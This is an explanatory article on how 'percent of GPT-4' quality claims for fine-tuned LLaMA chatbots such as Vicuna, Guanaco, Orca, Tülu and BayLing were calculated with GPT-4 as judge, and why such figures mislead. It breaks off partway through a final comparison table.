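# Claims that a fine-tuned LLaMA model reaches "95% of GPT-4" quality, and how such comparisons are judged

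## What does "95% of GPT-4" say about a fine-tuned model?

The claim "95% of GPT-4" compares the quality of a small language model with that of GPT-4, a large model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Within weeks, university groups and independent developers were publishing chatbots built for a few hundred dollars on top of a model from Meta, and claiming that they reached some percentage of the quality of OpenAI's products. The developers usually got this percentage by asking GPT-4 to score both models' answers. Such claims are still common in 2026, although the models have changed and a phrase such as "on par with" often replaces the percentage.

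### Base models, fine-tuning and imitation

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a document, it calculates how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. (The unit is strictly a token, which may be a word or part of one.) The calculation uses billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running it over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next.

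A model that has had only this training is a base model. It has learned a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming, but it hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. If a user types "How do I descale a kettle?", a base model may produce instructions, or it may produce four more questions like those on a household forum. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch page for that model, likewise warns that the GPT-4 base model's responses could be far from what a user intended.

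To fine-tune a base model, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers, until an answer becomes the likely continuation of a request. This costs far less than the original training. *Vicuna* (2023), in which the university research group LMSYS announced a chatbot built on a Meta base model, lists 135,000 hours of graphics-processor time for the base model and about $300 for the fine-tuning.

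A developer needs a model's weights to fine-tune it freely. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights secret and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its answer. Other companies release models with open weights, which anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but Nagle and Yue (2025) point out in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that the Open Source Initiative's definition also requires the source code, the architecture and the training data. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, found that most of the studies in its sample that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights.

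Meta's LLaMA made this kind of work practical for small groups. *LLaMA* (2023), published that February, describes base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, which Meta trained only on publicly available data and presented as competitive with the best models of the time. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which included chat versions it had fine-tuned itself. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists Alpaca, Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala among the fine-tuned descendants of the first LLaMA. Most of the early percentage claims are about models from this family.

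A university group still needed good answers to train on. OpenAI had paid people for them. The page that introduced ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2022) describes trainers who wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative answers from the model by quality. A university group could hardly afford this on the same scale, but it could take its answers from a model that had already been trained this way. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "model imitation" for collecting a stronger model's outputs and fine-tuning a weaker model on them, which produces an "imitation model".

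Developers can pay for a model's outputs through its API or collect conversations that users have posted on the web. Stanford's Alpaca team spent about $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. The Vicuna team took some 70,000 conversations for free from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT sessions. According to the technology site The Decoder's *Vicuna* article, this is why Vicuna cost half as much as Alpaca despite being almost twice the size. An imitation model may copy its source on a single task, such as answering factual questions about Wikipedia entries, or across everything that users ask of it. A claim to have reached 95% of GPT-4, with no task specified, is about the full range of user requests.

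### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in spring 2023

Many of the claims blur the distinction between ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were different models at the time. ChatGPT opened in 2022 as a free service, using a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned from one in its GPT-3.5 series. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Within ChatGPT, OpenAI offered it only to paying Plus subscribers, with a cap on use, and outside developers had to join a waiting list. Anyone using ChatGPT for free that spring was therefore using GPT-3.5.

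GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on hard tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. It also said that the difference "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough.

It matters whether GPT-4 or ChatGPT is the reference model, the one whose result counts as 100%. Suppose GPT-4 scores 800 on some test, ChatGPT 700 and a small imitation model 665 (the numbers are invented). The small model has reached 95% of ChatGPT's score and 83% of GPT-4's. The two references are easier to confuse because GPT-4 is often also the judge that assigns the scores. The title of the Vicuna announcement includes both names, with GPT-4 as the judge and ChatGPT as the reference model, and a hurried reader can easily misread the claim as "90% of GPT-4".

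### Marking answers that have no key

Some tests can be marked automatically. MMLU, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a short script can compare a model's choices with the answer key. A computer can also mark programming exercises by running the code and checking its output.

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. If a user asks for a letter requesting the return of a deposit from a landlord, thousands of different letters would be acceptable. Similarity to an examiner's prepared example doesn't reliably show quality, because a good letter may share hardly a sentence with it, while a bad one may share most of its sentences and get the law wrong. Someone has to read the letter and weigh its accuracy against its tone and length, and two careful readers may disagree.

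Researchers can pay people to judge models' answers. Gudibande and colleagues recruited about 70 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, at roughly $15 an hour, to compare answers to 255 prompts. For each comparison, a worker saw two unlabeled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The researchers had removed all coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers could not reliably review the answers. Experts could have judged the coding answers, but they cost more and are harder to find, and a team that changes its model every few days needs new ratings each time.

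GPT-4 looked like a way to avoid this expense. The developer writes a prompt that contains the question, the answers and instructions for marking, and GPT-4 returns marks or a preference, often with written reasons. A language model used this way is called a judge. At launch, OpenAI charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of input and 6 cents per thousand of output. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, enough for a question and two answers of a few hundred words each, plus a verdict of 200 tokens, cost about 4 cents. Marking 80 questions cost about $3.40, which is what one of the crowd workers above earned in 14 minutes.

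According to LMSYS, good chatbots could already handle the questions that Stanford had used for Alpaca, so human readers had trouble telling their answers apart. OpenAI also used models to grade tests in its own work. The software framework for testing models that it released with GPT-4 included a template for such tests, and OpenAI remarked that GPT-4 was "surprisingly capable of checking its own work".

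### Three things that "95%" can mean

If a developer announces that a fine-tuned model has "95% of GPT-4's quality", the number could come from at least three different calculations. All the figures in the examples are invented.

The developer may have asked a judge to mark both models' answers to 100 questions, each out of 10. If GPT-4's answers received 800 marks in total and the fine-tuned model's received 760, the fine-tuned model scored 95% of GPT-4's total, with an average of 7.6 marks per answer against GPT-4's 8.0. The claims of 2023 usually use this relative score, which is calculated without counting how many answers were correct.

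The 95% may instead be a win rate against a weaker third model. For each of 100 questions, a judge model or a person compares the two models' answers and picks the better one. If the fine-tuned model wins 95 times, its win rate is 95%. GPT-4 may have been the judge, but its own answers weren't compared, so the win rate isn't direct evidence of how close the fine-tuned model comes to GPT-4. A careless writer could still shorten "preferred 95% of the time, according to GPT-4" to "95% of GPT-4".

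Win rates cause trouble even when GPT-4 is the opponent, because parity on this scale lies at 50%. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would win about half of its contests against it, and one that won 95 out of 100 would be far better. (Elo ratings, which many public rankings use, condense the results of a large number of such contests into one figure per model.)

A test with an answer key can be scored without a judge. If GPT-4 gets 80 of 100 questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 76, the fine-tuned model reaches 95% of GPT-4's score. Anyone with the key can recount the answers, which is an advantage over a judge's marks, but the percentage covers only what the test covers. It can also make the models seem closer than their error counts do. In this example, the fine-tuned model makes 24 mistakes and GPT-4 makes 20, a difference of 20%.

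No general formula converts one of these figures into another. A model with a relative score of 95% might win a third of its comparisons with GPT-4 or hardly any, depending on how the judge's scores vary across questions. Its accuracy on a medical knowledge test could be almost anything.

### Who relies on the claims

Software developers have the most direct use for such a figure, because they usually pay for a model by the token and prices differ widely. Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, between May and September 2025. Eastwood describes their work in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, an article for MIT's business school. The article gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and 23 cents for open ones, and reports that open models averaged 89.6% of the performance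 of closed ones. Eastwood compares the choice to that of a grocery shopper who finds a generic product 90% as good as the brand and 87% cheaper. Developers can see the price on their bill, but the performance figure has to be derived, in this case from benchmark results and a site that collects users' preferences.

Nagle and Yue say the prevailing view in the industry is that price and performance should largely determine which model people use. They cite a widely circulated memo that leaked from Google in 2023, "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Gudibande and colleagues thought percentage claims such as Vicuna's 90% fed the same belief. These figures had spread through the technology community and led many people to expect that the top AI companies would soon have no advantage left. But about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter still went through closed models, so developers evidently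 consider other factors too, or do not trust the comparisons.

Companies that buy or adopt AI products encounter looser versions of these claims. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, said that its Composer 2 model performed on par with leading American systems at a lower cost. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the company later disclosed it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called the Chinese model Qwen "fast and cheap". IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the delivery company DoorDash thinks it could need six months to replace one such model.

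Both of those figures come from a congressional inquiry. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American firms' adoption of Chinese open-weight models. They explain the trend partly by comparing the models with American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which Garbarino chairs, describes the models as "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems", and one finding attributes adoption partly to "near-frontier performance". According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the news site The Record, the recommendations include barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an American initiative to build open-weight models.

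The case for these measures depends on how close the Chinese models are to American ones in quality. If they were clearly worse, fewer firms would want them and an American substitute would be easier to supply. The chairmen also accuse Chinese developers of using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities. This is model imitation by large companies, and the threat to American firms depends on how much ability a model can gain from another model's outputs.

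Even the chairmen's finding that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative depends on the measure used. A month before their report, Meta had released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, compared with 65 billion for the largest of the first LLaMA models. In the newsletter article *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) placed it behind the best Chinese models but judged that the gap between the two countries had shrunk by roughly half. Lambert considered that American open models had gone from being largely irrelevant to users who need the best performance to being "behind but relevant".

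## How was a figure such as 95% calculated?

Most of the percentages go back to a procedure that LMSYS published with Vicuna on 30 March 2023. The team compared five chatbots: ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Stanford's Alpaca, Vicuna, and the LLaMA base model Vicuna was built from. Within a few months, other groups had reused the questions, the instructions to the judge, or the arithmetic. Some also changed details that moved the result by several points.

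### The Vicuna procedure

The team picked eight categories and had GPT-4 write the questions. The 80 Vicuna questions consist of ten from each category. The categories include role play, Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up), and a combined coding and mathematics category. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *BayLing*, count seven coding questions and three in mathematics. Few of the 80 questions have an answer that a computer could check.

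Each chatbot answered all 80 questions. For every question, the team then sent GPT-4 a single prompt containing the question, Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer. *Orca* (Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper that reused the method, reprints the wording. In the prompt, the answers are labelled Assistant 1 and Assistant 2, and GPT-4 is told to rate their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 has to give each answer one overall mark from 1 to 10, with no rule for weighing the four qualities against each other, so an accurate answer with little detail could score higher or lower than a detailed answer with a mistake in it.

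The prompt tells GPT-4 to print the two marks on the first line and explain them underneath. Because a language model writes its text in order, it gives the marks before it writes any reasons for them. The prompt also tells GPT-4 to avoid bias and ignore the order of the answers, but in later tests it did not reliably follow this instruction.

The rest is addition and one division. If GPT-4 gives Vicuna's answers the marks $m_1$ to $m_{80}$ and ChatGPT's answers to the same questions the marks $r_1$ to $r_{80}$, then

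$$\text{relative score} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_{80}}{r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_{80}} \times 100\%$$

ChatGPT scored 693.0 out of a possible 800, and Vicuna scored 638.0. Dividing 638.0 by 693.0 gives 92%. ChatGPT averaged 8.7 marks per question and Vicuna averaged 8.0, so the 8% gap is about 0.7 marks on a ten-point scale.

LMSYS rounded this down to "90%*" in the title. In the footnote, it called the test "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and asked for more rigorous work. Further down, it wrote that the approach was not yet rigorous and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and math answers. It later added a note pointing to a longer study of the method. LMSYS was open about these weaknesses, but the number was much easier to repeat than the footnote.

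The opening paragraph of the announcement also uses "more than 90%*" for two different measures. The first is a relative score, for the claim that Vicuna reaches more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard. The second is a win rate, for the claim that it outperforms LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. The corresponding figure against ChatGPT was only 45%, the share of questions on which GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer as better on the other 55%. The 45% and the 92% relative score come from the same marks for the same answers.

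### Vicuna's marks changed with its opponent

LMSYS published a table of the totals for all four pairings. The version below adds two columns on the right, one calculated from those totals and the other giving the bar heights from a chart at the top of the announcement.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Opponent's total × 92.1% ÷ Vicuna's total | Bar in the chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
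| LLaMA-13B | 513.0 | 694.0 | 68.1% | 68% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583.0 | 704.0 | 76.2% | 76% |
| Bard | 664.0 | 655.5 | 93.3% | 93% |
| ChatGPT | 693.0 | 638.0 | 100% | 100% |

The team describes collecting one set of answers from each chatbot, so the same 80 Vicuna answers apparently received 638 marks when judged alongside ChatGPT's and 704 when judged alongside Alpaca's. That 66-mark difference is larger than the 55 marks that separated Vicuna from ChatGPT in the comparison that produced the headline figure.

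Vicuna received around 700 marks against each of the weaker open models, but around 650 or less against each of the commercial ones. The most natural explanation is that GPT-4 graded both answers together, and a decent answer looks better beside a poor one. Some of the variation may be chance, since a language model can return different marks for the same prompt, but the consistent gap between open and commercial opponents fits the first explanation well.

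A model's total therefore depends on which other model's answers GPT-4 graded alongside its own, so totals from different pairings can't be meaningfully compared. For example, dividing the 704 marks that Vicuna earned against Alpaca by the 693 that ChatGPT earned in a different pairing would put Vicuna at 102% of ChatGPT. LMSYS didn't do this.

### How the chart put five models on one scale

The chart nevertheless puts all five models on one scale, with ChatGPT at 100%. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, gives the other values as 68% for LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca, 92% for Vicuna and 93% for Bard. But the published pairings all include Vicuna, so none compares LLaMA, Alpaca or Bard directly with ChatGPT.

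The announcement gives no formula for the bars, but their heights match the product of two ratios: the model's marks divided by Vicuna's, and Vicuna's marks divided by ChatGPT's. LLaMA earned 513 marks to Vicuna's 694, or 73.9%, and Vicuna earned 92.1% of ChatGPT's marks, which gives LLaMA 68.1%. The same calculation matches the bars for Alpaca and Bard. This is a reconstruction, but three matches to the nearest whole percent are unlikely to be a coincidence. Dividing each total by ChatGPT's 693 does not produce the bars, since it gives 74% for LLaMA, 84% for Alpaca and 96% for Bard.

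Chaining ratios this way assumes that they carry over from one pairing to another. If Alpaca gets 83% of Vicuna's marks and Vicuna gets 92% of ChatGPT's, then Alpaca should get 76% of ChatGPT's marks when GPT-4 compares the two directly. We can test this assumption with results from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 marked many models directly against ChatGPT on the Vicuna questions. Bard got 94.8%, close to the chart's 93%. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca's examples got 69.4%, well below the chart's 76%, although this was the researchers' own version of Alpaca and may have been somewhat worse than the one LMSYS used.

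The same experiment can be used to convert Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's score into an estimated percentage of GPT-4's. Dettmers and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which marked its own answers and scored 114.5% of ChatGPT's total. A model at 92% of ChatGPT's total should then be at 92 ÷ 114.5, or about 80%, of GPT-4's. Mukherjee and colleagues compared Vicuna with GPT-4 directly, on the same 80 questions, and got 73.8%.

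Part of this gap could come from the order of the answers, because Mukherjee's team always put the reference model's answer first, while 114.5% is an average over both orders. The separate orders gave 110.1% and 119.4%. Chaining with these figures puts Vicuna at 84% or 77% of GPT-4, both still too high. The original estimate was six points above the measured figure, which is a good reason to treat any chained percentage as a rough guess.

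### Guanaco

QLoRA reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning by storing the base model's weights at low precision, leaving them unchanged, and training a small set of additional weights. Dettmers and colleagues, at the University of Washington, used it to turn LLaMA into a family of chatbots named Guanaco. The largest has 65 billion parameters and took 24 hours to fine-tune on one graphics processor. According to the QLoRA paper's abstract, this model reached "99.3% of the performance level of ChatGPT".

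Guanaco's training examples come from Open Assistant, a volunteer project whose rules forbade contributors from using GPT models, so it isn't an imitation model. But its team used LMSYS's 80 questions and scoring method, with one improvement. They had GPT-4 mark every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. Guanaco got 96.7% of ChatGPT's marks in one order and 101.9% in the other, for a mean of 99.3%.

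The paper doesn't express its 99.3% score as a percentage of GPT-4. Dividing it by GPT-4's 114.5% gives about 87%, so a reader who remembered the abstract as "99% of GPT-4" would be off by about 12 points. The table that includes the 99.3% score lists GPT-4 in its top row.

Dettmers and colleagues were wary of the scores. They noted wide confidence intervals (4.4 points either way for the 99.3%), which they thought might arise because nobody had specified what an 8 out of 10 means across different kinds of questions. They recommended Elo ratings instead, which only require the judge to decide which of two answers is better. Guanaco 65B's Elo rating from human judges implied that it would beat GPT-4 about 30% of the time. They also found that the Vicuna questions favoured open models. ChatGPT ranked just above Guanaco on a larger set of 953 questions from Open Assistant, with GPT-4 again as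 the judge.

The same table contains a new result for Vicuna, 94.9% of ChatGPT, compared with the 92% that LMSYS had found. Most of the difference seems to come from averaging over both orders, since Vicuna got 91.2% when ChatGPT's answer came first. But the 33-billion-parameter Open Assistant model has the same four entries as Vicuna: 91.2%, 98.7%, a mean of 94.9% and a margin of 4.5 points. Two models of different sizes, with different training data, are unlikely to agree to the decimal in all four columns, so somebody probably copied a row by mistake. In the paper's text, Guanaco 33B is three points ahead of Vicuna, which fits the Vicuna row and suggests that the Open Assistant numbers are the wrong ones, unless that sentence was based on the table.

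### Orca

Orca is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its evaluation is the most informative of the group because Mukherjee and colleagues used both ChatGPT and GPT-4 as reference models and added two more sets of questions. The first, "Awesome Prompts", asks the chatbot to play roles such as a life coach, an astrologer or a lawyer for start-ups. The second, the WizardLM prompts, comes from the developers of another imitation model and draws on real tasks that cover 29 skills, including debugging and academic writing. GPT-4 judged all the answers.

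| Questions | Number | Vicuna, % of ChatGPT | Vicuna, % of GPT-4 | Orca, % of ChatGPT | Orca, % of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna questions | 80 | 92 | 73.8 | 101.5 | 87.7 |
| Awesome Prompts | 164 | 86.5 | 77.8 | 98.1 | 89.3 |
| WizardLM prompts | 218 | 77.1 | 69.1 | 84.9 | 78.4 |
| Average | | 85.2 | 73.6 | 94.8 | 85.1 |

The paper summarises the last row by saying that Orca "retains 95% of ChatGPT quality and 85% of GPT-4 quality". The 95% figure compares Orca with ChatGPT, although GPT-4 appears in the same sentence.

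The 95% also depends on how the researchers combined the three sets. They gave each set equal weight, although there are almost three times as many WizardLM prompts as Vicuna questions. Weighting the sets by their number of questions lowers the averages to about 92% of ChatGPT and 84% of GPT-4. Neither way of averaging is wrong, but the choice changes the ChatGPT figure by more than two points.

The choice of questions matters more. Orca scored 101.5% of ChatGPT's total on the Vicuna questions and 84.9% on the WizardLM prompts. The first chart in the paper uses the Vicuna questions, so it has Orca slightly ahead of ChatGPT. "Better than ChatGPT", "95% of ChatGPT", "85% of GPT-4" and "78% of GPT-4" are all accurate descriptions of results in this one table, with the same judge and the same marking scheme. (The paper also reports exam results, on which Orca was much further behind GPT-4.)

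The table provides another check on chaining, because if ratios carried over perfectly, any third model would give the same score for GPT-4 relative to ChatGPT. On the Vicuna questions, Vicuna's two scores imply that GPT-4 is at 125% of ChatGPT, while Orca's imply 116%. The results are closer on Awesome Prompts (111% and 110%) and the WizardLM prompts (112% and 108%). On all three sets, the scores of Vicuna, the weaker model, imply a larger lead for GPT-4. Chaining seems to work tolerably for models of similar strength. Orca's result supports this, since 101.5 ÷ 114.5 gives 89% and the measured value is 87.7%. The 87% estimate for Guanaco is therefore probably not far off, although these papers include no direct measurement of it.

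The order of the answers can also change the score. In a footnote, Mukherjee and colleagues report that Vicuna's 77.1% on the WizardLM prompts rises to 84.87% if its answer comes first, which they say is close to the number WizardLM's developers had reported.

### Tülu

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, published two percentages that look like Orca's but were calculated quite differently. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, fine-tuned LLaMA models on a dozen public datasets and used the name Tülu for those trained on a mixture of the better datasets. According to the abstract, the best model in any given evaluation reaches on average 87% of ChatGPT's performance and 73% of GPT-4's.

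These figures come from six tests the researchers ran: multiple-choice knowledge questions, school mathematics, reasoning puzzles, reading questions in several languages, programming, and AlpacaEval. The first five are scored with answer keys or by running code. Only AlpacaEval uses a judge, and its result is a win rate against Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so none of the figures is a relative score in the Vicuna sense.

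"The best model" also changes from test to test. A 65-billion-parameter model that the team had fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations did best on knowledge, programming and AlpacaEval, while one trained on human-written data did best in mathematics. A smaller Tülu built on Llama 2 had the top score on the multilingual questions, and the original LLaMA 65B beat every fine-tuned version on the reasoning puzzles. The 87% therefore combines the best result from each test, and no single model reached it.

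Recalculating from the main results gives 87% of ChatGPT, as published, but 71% of GPT-4 instead of the published 73%. The difference is small and may be due to a choice of tests or models that the abstract doesn't explain. The results for an actual model are more useful. Tülu 65B averaged 56.7 points over the six tests, compared with 72.3 for ChatGPT and 86.9 for GPT-4, so it reached 78% of ChatGPT's score and 65% of GPT-4's.

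Even these averages combine very different results across tasks. Tülu 65B scored 109% of ChatGPT's result on the multilingual questions and 56% in programming. Wang and colleagues concluded that their models lagged behind ChatGPT and GPT-4, contrary to earlier claims of parity, and cited the Vicuna announcement as one such claim.

### Who claimed 95% of GPT-4?

*BayLing*, a paper by a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, comes closest to claiming that a model reaches 95% of GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their model "achieves 95% of single-turn translation capability compared to GPT-4". They fine-tuned LLaMA on the Alpaca and ShareGPT data, together with 160,000 examples of conversations about translations, in which a user asks for changes such as a rhyme or a shorter sentence. None of the announcements of Vicuna, Guanaco, Orca and Tülu puts a model at 95% of GPT-4.

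A primary source does use "95%" and "GPT-4" in one sentence, about a fine-tuned LLaMA model called BayLing-13B. But the claim covers only translation between English and Chinese and between English and German. The scores come from COMET, a program that scores a translation by its similarity in meaning, not from grading by GPT-4. From Chinese into English, BayLing-13B scored 77.72, which is 94% of GPT-4's 82.79. In the other three directions, it reached 97%, 97% and 95% of GPT-4's score.

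A ratio of COMET scores is hard to interpret, because even poor systems score high. From Chinese into English, Vicuna was the worst of the eleven systems compared, yet its score of 73.35 was 89% of GPT-4's. BayLing's 94% is therefore a little less than halfway between the worst system and the best. Zhang and colleagues also calculated BLEU, an older measure that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BayLing's BLEU scores for the same four directions were 74%, 86%, 81% and 72% of GPT-4's. The researchers had a reason for choosing COMET, which they describe as the measure that agrees best with human opinion, but their headline number would have been about 78% with BLEU.

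The abstract of *BayLing* also reports that the model achieved 96% of GPT-3.5's performance in interactive translation, according to human annotators, and 89% on general tasks. The 96% figure is another example of how much scores and rankings can differ. The annotators rated five systems, and for translation quality they ranked ChatGPT first in 50% of cases and BayLing-13B first in 18%.

The 89% comes from the Vicuna procedure, which the team extended with follow-up questions and a Chinese version. On the original English questions, BayLing scored 631 and GPT-3.5 scored 694, a ratio of 91%. Dividing this by GPT-4's 114.5% of GPT-3.5's score gives about 79% of GPT-4, though combining the ratios makes the estimate uncertain. BayLing, the only LLaMA model in these papers with a literal claim to 95% of GPT-4, was therefore probably nearer 80% for general chat.

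A different 95% appeared on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in September 2023. kcorbitt (2023), in *Fine-tune your own Llama 2 to replace GPT-3.5/4*, described a model with 7 billion parameters that matched GPT-4's labels, the categories it assigned to pieces of text, 95% of the time on a test set. The figure is the number of cases in which the two models chose the same label, divided by the total number of cases. GPT-4's labels serve as the answer key, so any disagreement counts against the fine-tuned model, even if GPT-4 was wrong. kcorbitt added that the correct answer was often ambiguous in the remaining 5%. The claim is easy to check and applies to only one labelling task.

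Sellers of fine-tuning services have used similar numbers. Together AI's post *Fine-tuning Llama-3 to get 90% of GPT-4’s performance* is about training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a customer's own data so that it does well at that customer's tasks. Readers who see only the title could easily take it for a claim about general ability.

Another 95% figure is purely a win rate. Xwin-LM, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, won 95.57% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against Davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge.

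The most common mistake is probably to confuse the judge with the reference model. Several well-known results are almost exactly 95% of ChatGPT's score, with GPT-4 as the judge. Orca averaged 94.8%, and the QLoRA paper reports 94.9% for Vicuna and 94.8% for Bard. Readers can't know which of these figures a given speaker has in mind, and the speaker may not know either.

Even when a figure such as "95% of ChatGPT" is correct, "ChatGPT" can refer to more than one product. Dettmers and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI sold through its API. Zhang and colleagues used the ChatGPT website for their human evaluation and said it was more powerful than the API model.

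### How the figures spread

The Vicuna chart reached a much wider audience through the "no moat" memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in the newsletter SemiAnalysis on 4 May 2023, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said they had verified its authenticity, that it represented the opinion of one Google researcher, and that they disagreed with it. Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, called it "something of a bombshell" the same day.

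The memo's version of the chart added labels showing that two weeks separated LLaMA from Alpaca and one week separated Alpaca from Vicuna. These labels made a comparison of five chatbots appear to show open models rising from 68% to 92% of ChatGPT's quality in three weeks. Extending the line would take it past 100% within days. The bars for LLaMA and Alpaca were the ones that depended on chaining.

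The memo's timeline entry on Vicuna is headed "A 13B model achieves 'parity' with Bard", which fits the chart's bars of 92% and 93%. The entry also calls the evaluation method "suspect", but the author still used the chart and argued elsewhere in the memo that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The memo mentions two other tests that support this view. In one, people preferred the Koala chatbot to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. In the other, people preferred the Open Assistant model 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. But these tests also rely on judgements about which of two answers people like better, and the memo doesn't compare open models with ChatGPT on a test with an answer key.

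Later accounts sometimes get the models' origins wrong. *Evolution of Meta's LLaMA Models*, an October 2025 survey by Abdulla, Zubiaga and colleagues, lists Vicuna among the notable fine-tuned models but credits it to CarperAI, a different group. A reader trying to trace the 92% from that survey would first look for the wrong announcement and might never find the footnote.

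## What does a percentage of quality measure, and how precise is it?

Saying that one quantity is 92% of another makes sense only on a scale with a true zero and equal steps. Money has both, since a person with zero dollars has no money and every dollar is worth the same. Degrees Celsius have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so ratios between temperatures depend on the scale. 10 is 50% of 20 in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68, which gives 74%. The scores GPT-4 gives from 1 to 10 also lack a true zero, and their steps may not be equal.

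### Marks without a zero

The lowest mark in the Vicuna procedure is 1, so even a blank answer would earn something. (Mukherjee and colleagues describe the scale as 0 to 10, although the prompt they reprint has 1 to 10.) If LMSYS had used a scale from 0 to 9 and GPT-4 had given every answer one mark less, the gaps between the chatbots would stay the same. But Vicuna's total would fall from 638 to 558 and ChatGPT's from 693 to 613, which would lower Vicuna's relative score from 92% to 91%. The change would be larger for models that score lower, and the base LLaMA model would fall from 68% in the Vicuna chart to 64%.

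One mark is probably too small a correction, because GPT-4 can leave much of the scale unused. Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates*, had pairs of models debate each of 25 topics twice, swapping sides the second time, and GPT-4 marked both debaters. In the 50 debates between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all 100 marks were between 6 and 9. If one model got a 6 every time and its opponent a 9, the weaker model would still have a relative score of 67%.

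A direct comparison gives a result close to the chart's chained figure of 68% for base LLaMA. *Lion* (2023), a paper about another LLaMA model trained on ChatGPT's answers, puts the 13-billion-parameter base model at 69.2% of ChatGPT on the Vicuna questions, or 68.2% with a modified procedure intended to reduce the judge's bias.

A base model often fails to do what the user asks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a conversation in which a user asks LLaMA-13B for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect the user's daily life. Its first example was an increase in the money supply. The second was the same increase and a lower discount rate, and the third was the second with the increase in the money supply listed again. Few people would say that a model that answers like this has two thirds of ChatGPT's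 quality.

We could measure from the base model instead. On the chart, Vicuna is 24 points above base LLaMA and ChatGPT is 32 points above it, so fine-tuning took Vicuna about 75% of the way from its base model to ChatGPT. But the base model isn't a true zero, because other models have scored lower. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model on FLAN v2, a large collection of existing language tasks, and it got only 38% of ChatGPT's score.

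The base model's percentage also changes greatly from one set of questions to another. Zheng's team, which included many of Vicuna's developers, wrote MT-Bench to distinguish between chatbots better than the Vicuna questions did. It has 80 questions across eight categories, each question with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marks each model's answers from 1 to 10 without seeing a rival's, and the model's score is the average of its 160 marks. LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and GPT-3.5 averaged 7.94, so the base model scored 33% of GPT-3.5's average. On the Vicuna questions, also marked by GPT-4, it scored about 68%. Both the questions and the way of marking changed, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributed to the difference.

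### Vicuna-13B as a share of GPT-4

In spring 2023, several groups tested Vicuna-13B and GPT-4 on the same benchmarks. The results below for the Vicuna questions, AGIEval and BIG-Bench Hard come from Mukherjee and colleagues. The rest come from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), which covers votes and tests up to 19 June.

| Test | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 | Result for Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
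| Vicuna questions, marked by GPT-4 | | | 73.8% (relative score) |
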